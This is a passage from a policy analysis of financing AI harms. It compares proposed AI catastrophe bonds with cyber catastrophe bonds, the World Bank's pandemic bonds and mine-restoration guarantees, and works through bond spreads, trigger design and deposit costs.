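One suggested compromise would move money into escrow when the measured event happens and release it when a court confirms liability. Investors would know quickly that their money was at risk, but victims would still have to wait. The last lawsuit over Three Mile Island ended 24 years after the accident, and few investors would buy a three-year bond if their money could stay in escrow that long.

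Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026), in *AI Risk Bonds*, make a similar proposal for the harms of present-day AI, but leave each developer to choose its own trigger. They expect investors to demand a higher return if the trigger is vague or too narrow. In their model, the return settles where investors are indifferent between the bond and a safe asset:

(1 − p) × u(R) = u(r),

where p is the chance investors see of losing everything, R is what they get back per dollar if nothing happens, r is what the safe asset pays per dollar, and u is the value they place on the money, which is zero if they lose it all. For investors who don't mind risk, with p at 2% and r at 1.037, R is about 1.058, a spread of 2.1%. Investors who dislike risk want more.

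The equation undermines the claim about narrow triggers. A narrower trigger lowers p, so investors accept a lower return. They may object to vague wording, but have no reason to object to a trigger that almost never pays the victims. The model also takes p from investors' beliefs, so it shows how those beliefs become a price but not whether they are accurate.

### What investors charge for cyber risk

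Cyber catastrophe bonds are the nearest existing equivalent to bonds for extreme AI risk, because they also cover a man-made risk with a short loss history. Insurers began selling them in 2023. That year the insurer Axis issued one that pays investors 9.75% a year above the return on a Treasury money market fund, according to Insurance Journal.

The main market for cyber bonds grew from $785 million at the end of 2024 to $1.235 billion at the end of 2025, according to an analysis by the rating agency AM Best reported in Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced*. The largest issue, for the insurer Beazley, raised $300 million. The table applies several multiples to the developer's bond, which has a 2% expected loss.

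| Source of the multiple | Multiple | Spread | Yearly cost of $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average catastrophe bond, second quarter of 2026 | 2.29 | 4.6% | $23 million |
| Reti and Weil's AI bond | 5–7 | 10–14% | $50–70 million |
| Beazley's latest cyber bond | 5.1–8.5 | 10.2–17% | $51–85 million |
| Beazley's 2024 cyber bonds | 10.5–11.3 | 21–22.6% | $105–113 million |

The comparison is rough because multiples also vary with the expected loss, but Reti and Weil's price looks optimistic for a first AI bond. It matches what investors now charge for cyber risk. They have had several years to get used to that risk, and cyber insurers can show them claims from thousands of customers. AM Best suggests that the multiples fell partly because Beazley and Chubb had explained their portfolios and models to investors. That supports the case for disclosure, although an AI developer would have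 no comparable claims to disclose.

By September 2026, insurers had sold no new cyber bonds in the main market that year. Brittany Baker of the modelling firm CyberCube said sponsors were offering fewer bonds than investors wanted because ordinary reinsurance had become cheaper (Artemis' *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (2026)). The only cyber bond of the year renewed the reinsurer Hannover Re's parametric cover for cloud outages. A similar AI bond could pay when a leading model is unavailable for a set number of hours, but it would not cover losses from a model that stays online and misreads dates.

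Reti and Weil argue that if investors refused to buy AI bonds at plausible prices, this would suggest the risk is higher than developers or regulators assume. But investors could also refuse because they don't understand the trigger or don't trust the model behind the price.

Cyber bonds may already cover huge AI-enabled attacks, even if their terms don't mention AI. The investment manager Man Group expects existing cyber bonds to withstand disruption from AI models that can hack, such as Claude Mythos, because the bonds pay out only after very large single events (Artemis' *Reinsurance linked investment* (2026)). That reasoning covers a rise in ordinary attacks, but a single catastrophic attack could still trigger the bonds.

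### What happened to the pandemic bonds

The World Bank's pandemic bonds were already in place during a global disaster. The bank sold them, along with swaps, which are contracts that served the same purpose, so that the poorest countries would receive money in an outbreak (World Bank, 2017). Class A covered influenza and coronaviruses. Class B covered coronaviruses, Ebola and several other diseases, and was more likely to pay out.

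| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds | $225 million | $95 million |
| Swaps | $50 million | $55 million |
| Spread on the bonds | 6.5% | 11.1% |
| Share paid out for COVID-19 | 16.67% | 100% |
| Amount paid out | $45.84 million | $150 million |

According to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020), donor governments paid $107.2 million in premiums over three years, about 8.4% of the cover a year, and the bonds and swaps paid out $195.84 million to 64 countries. The payout exceeded the premiums, so the donors did well in purely financial terms.

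The trigger worked less well. It required at least 250 deaths in eligible countries, at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries, 12 weeks since the outbreak began, and exponential growth in cases. The 12 weeks ended on March 23, 2020, but no payment was due under the first growth calculation. Cases met the growth condition on March 31, the modelling firm AIR reported this in mid-April, and the last of the money reached the countries by the end of September. *Health as a "global public good"*, an early account of the scheme, had described payment within days of an outbreak meeting the criteria.

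The World Bank notes that the poorest countries had only 0.62% of the world's reported cases when the outbreak met the last condition, so the money still came early for them. But they got nothing from the bonds for the 2018 and 2019 Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, for which a separate cash fund paid $61.4 million. *The devil's in the detail* recounts that Lawrence Summers, a former chief economist of the World Bank, called the scheme "an embarrassing mistake". The World Bank did not renew it.

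Artemis' *World Bank pandemic bonds & swaps triggered, will pay out $195.84m* defends the trigger on the grounds that it also had to be transparent for investors and unlikely enough to keep the bonds affordable. An AI bond would face the same trade-off, but the event would be harder to define. Health officials can count deaths from a known virus, but there is no equivalent count for a new kind of AI failure.

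### Would investors know more than insurers?

Investors in both markets relied on specialist modellers. AIR was the only firm to model the pandemic bonds, and CyberCube analysed the risk for Axis. A firm modelling AI risk would have to use the same scenarios, evaluations and expert judgments as an insurer, so investors would start with no better information than insurers have. However, investors can spread a loss across a much larger pool of money.

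Bond prices can reflect new information sooner than a yearly premium because investors can trade bonds at any time. By March 2020 buyers were offering only cents on the dollar for the riskier pandemic bonds, Gulf Times reported, weeks before the official calculation confirmed the loss. An AI bond's price could likewise fall on the day a developer disclosed a serious incident. But the buyers of pandemic bonds were reacting to public case counts for an outbreak that had already begun, which is much easier than estimating the chance of one beforehand.

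The bond's price would be as hard to interpret as an insurer's quoted rate. A spread of 12% would imply an expected loss of 5.2% if it were today's average multiple of expected loss, and 1.4% if it were the highest multiple on Beazley's latest bond. Regulators could learn more from a change in the spread after a new model's release than from the level of the spread, if spreads on other catastrophe bonds stayed the same.

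An AI disaster might also cause a stock market crash. Reti and Weil accept that a disaster severe enough to trigger the bonds would probably lower the price of AI shares too. The bonds could still pay, because the money would already be in safe assets, unless the disaster also disabled the banks or payment systems that hold it. But investors might charge more to hold bonds that could lose money at the same time as their shares. Pension funds bought 42% of the riskier pandemic bonds, and a fund with $100 million in AI bonds and $1 billion in technology shares would lose $300 million if the same disaster wiped out the bonds and cut the shares by 20%.

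Reti and Weil suggest that investors could bet against technology shares to offset the loss. Those bets would lose money in years when the shares rose, so investors would want a higher spread to compensate. Cyber risk could still be related to share prices even if, as Man Group argues (Artemis), it is independent of the other risks in catastrophe bonds, such as hurricanes.

### Making developers put up their own money

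An assurance bond doesn't require persuading investors. Companies that mine gold, silver and other metals on American federal land must provide a financial guarantee for the full estimated cost of restoring the land, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. They can use cash, a bank's letter of credit or a surety bond, in which another company promises to pay.

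Guarantees for restoring mines have a mixed record. In November 2007 the Bureau of Land Management held $982 million in guarantees for 1,463 mining operations, and it reported that 52 of them were short by a total of $28 million. GAO's *Hardrock Mining* put the gap at $61 million. The bureau's figure was lower because it had compared total guarantees with total costs, so surpluses at some operations offset shortfalls at others. The gap was only about 6% of the money held, but a surplus at one mine can't pay to restore another. A later GAO review found 57 operations short by a total of about $24 million.

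Regulators also have to keep track of the guarantees. In 2018 the Forest Service held $251 million in guarantees but couldn't tell whether that was enough, because the information was in more than 500 paper files in 14 states (GAO). The form of the guarantee also matters. At three Nevada mines, an operator had backed $4.2 million of the cost with its own corporate guarantees, which became worthless when it went bankrupt, according to a GAO report quoted by the Idaho Conservation League (2019). A regulator should therefore refuse an AI developer's shares or promise to pay as a guarantee, since a disaster could make both worthless.

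A mine will certainly need restoring, and engineers can estimate the cost from the size of the pit. For AI, a regulator would have to start from a scenario. In the earlier example of malicious code in accounting software, the victims lost $5 billion. If the developer had $300 million of insurance, the regulator could ask for a guarantee of the other $4.7 billion, and revise the sum whenever a new model could do more damage. The regulator could calculate that sum without a probability, because the developer gets the money back if nothing happens, but would need at least a rough probability to decide which scenarios justify tying up so much money. An expert survey like the one Trout proposes for setting government insurance fees could help with that choice.

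A deposit could be cheaper than a catastrophe bond for a developer with plenty of cash. Suppose the developer deposits $2 billion in safe assets that earn 3.7%, and its shareholders expect a 10% return. If the yearly chance of losing the whole deposit is 2%, it would cost $166 million a year, made up of $126 million in forgone returns and $40 million in expected losses. A catastrophe bond of the same size would cost $200 million to $280 million a year at Reti and Weil's prices. The deposit would also give the developer more reason to take care, since its own money would be at stake.

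A young company whose shareholders expect a 20% return would pay about $366 million a year for the same deposit, including expected losses. It might prefer to buy a surety bond, but the firm guaranteeing payment would have to estimate how likely the company is to cause a disaster it can't pay for, and insurers are already struggling to estimate that.
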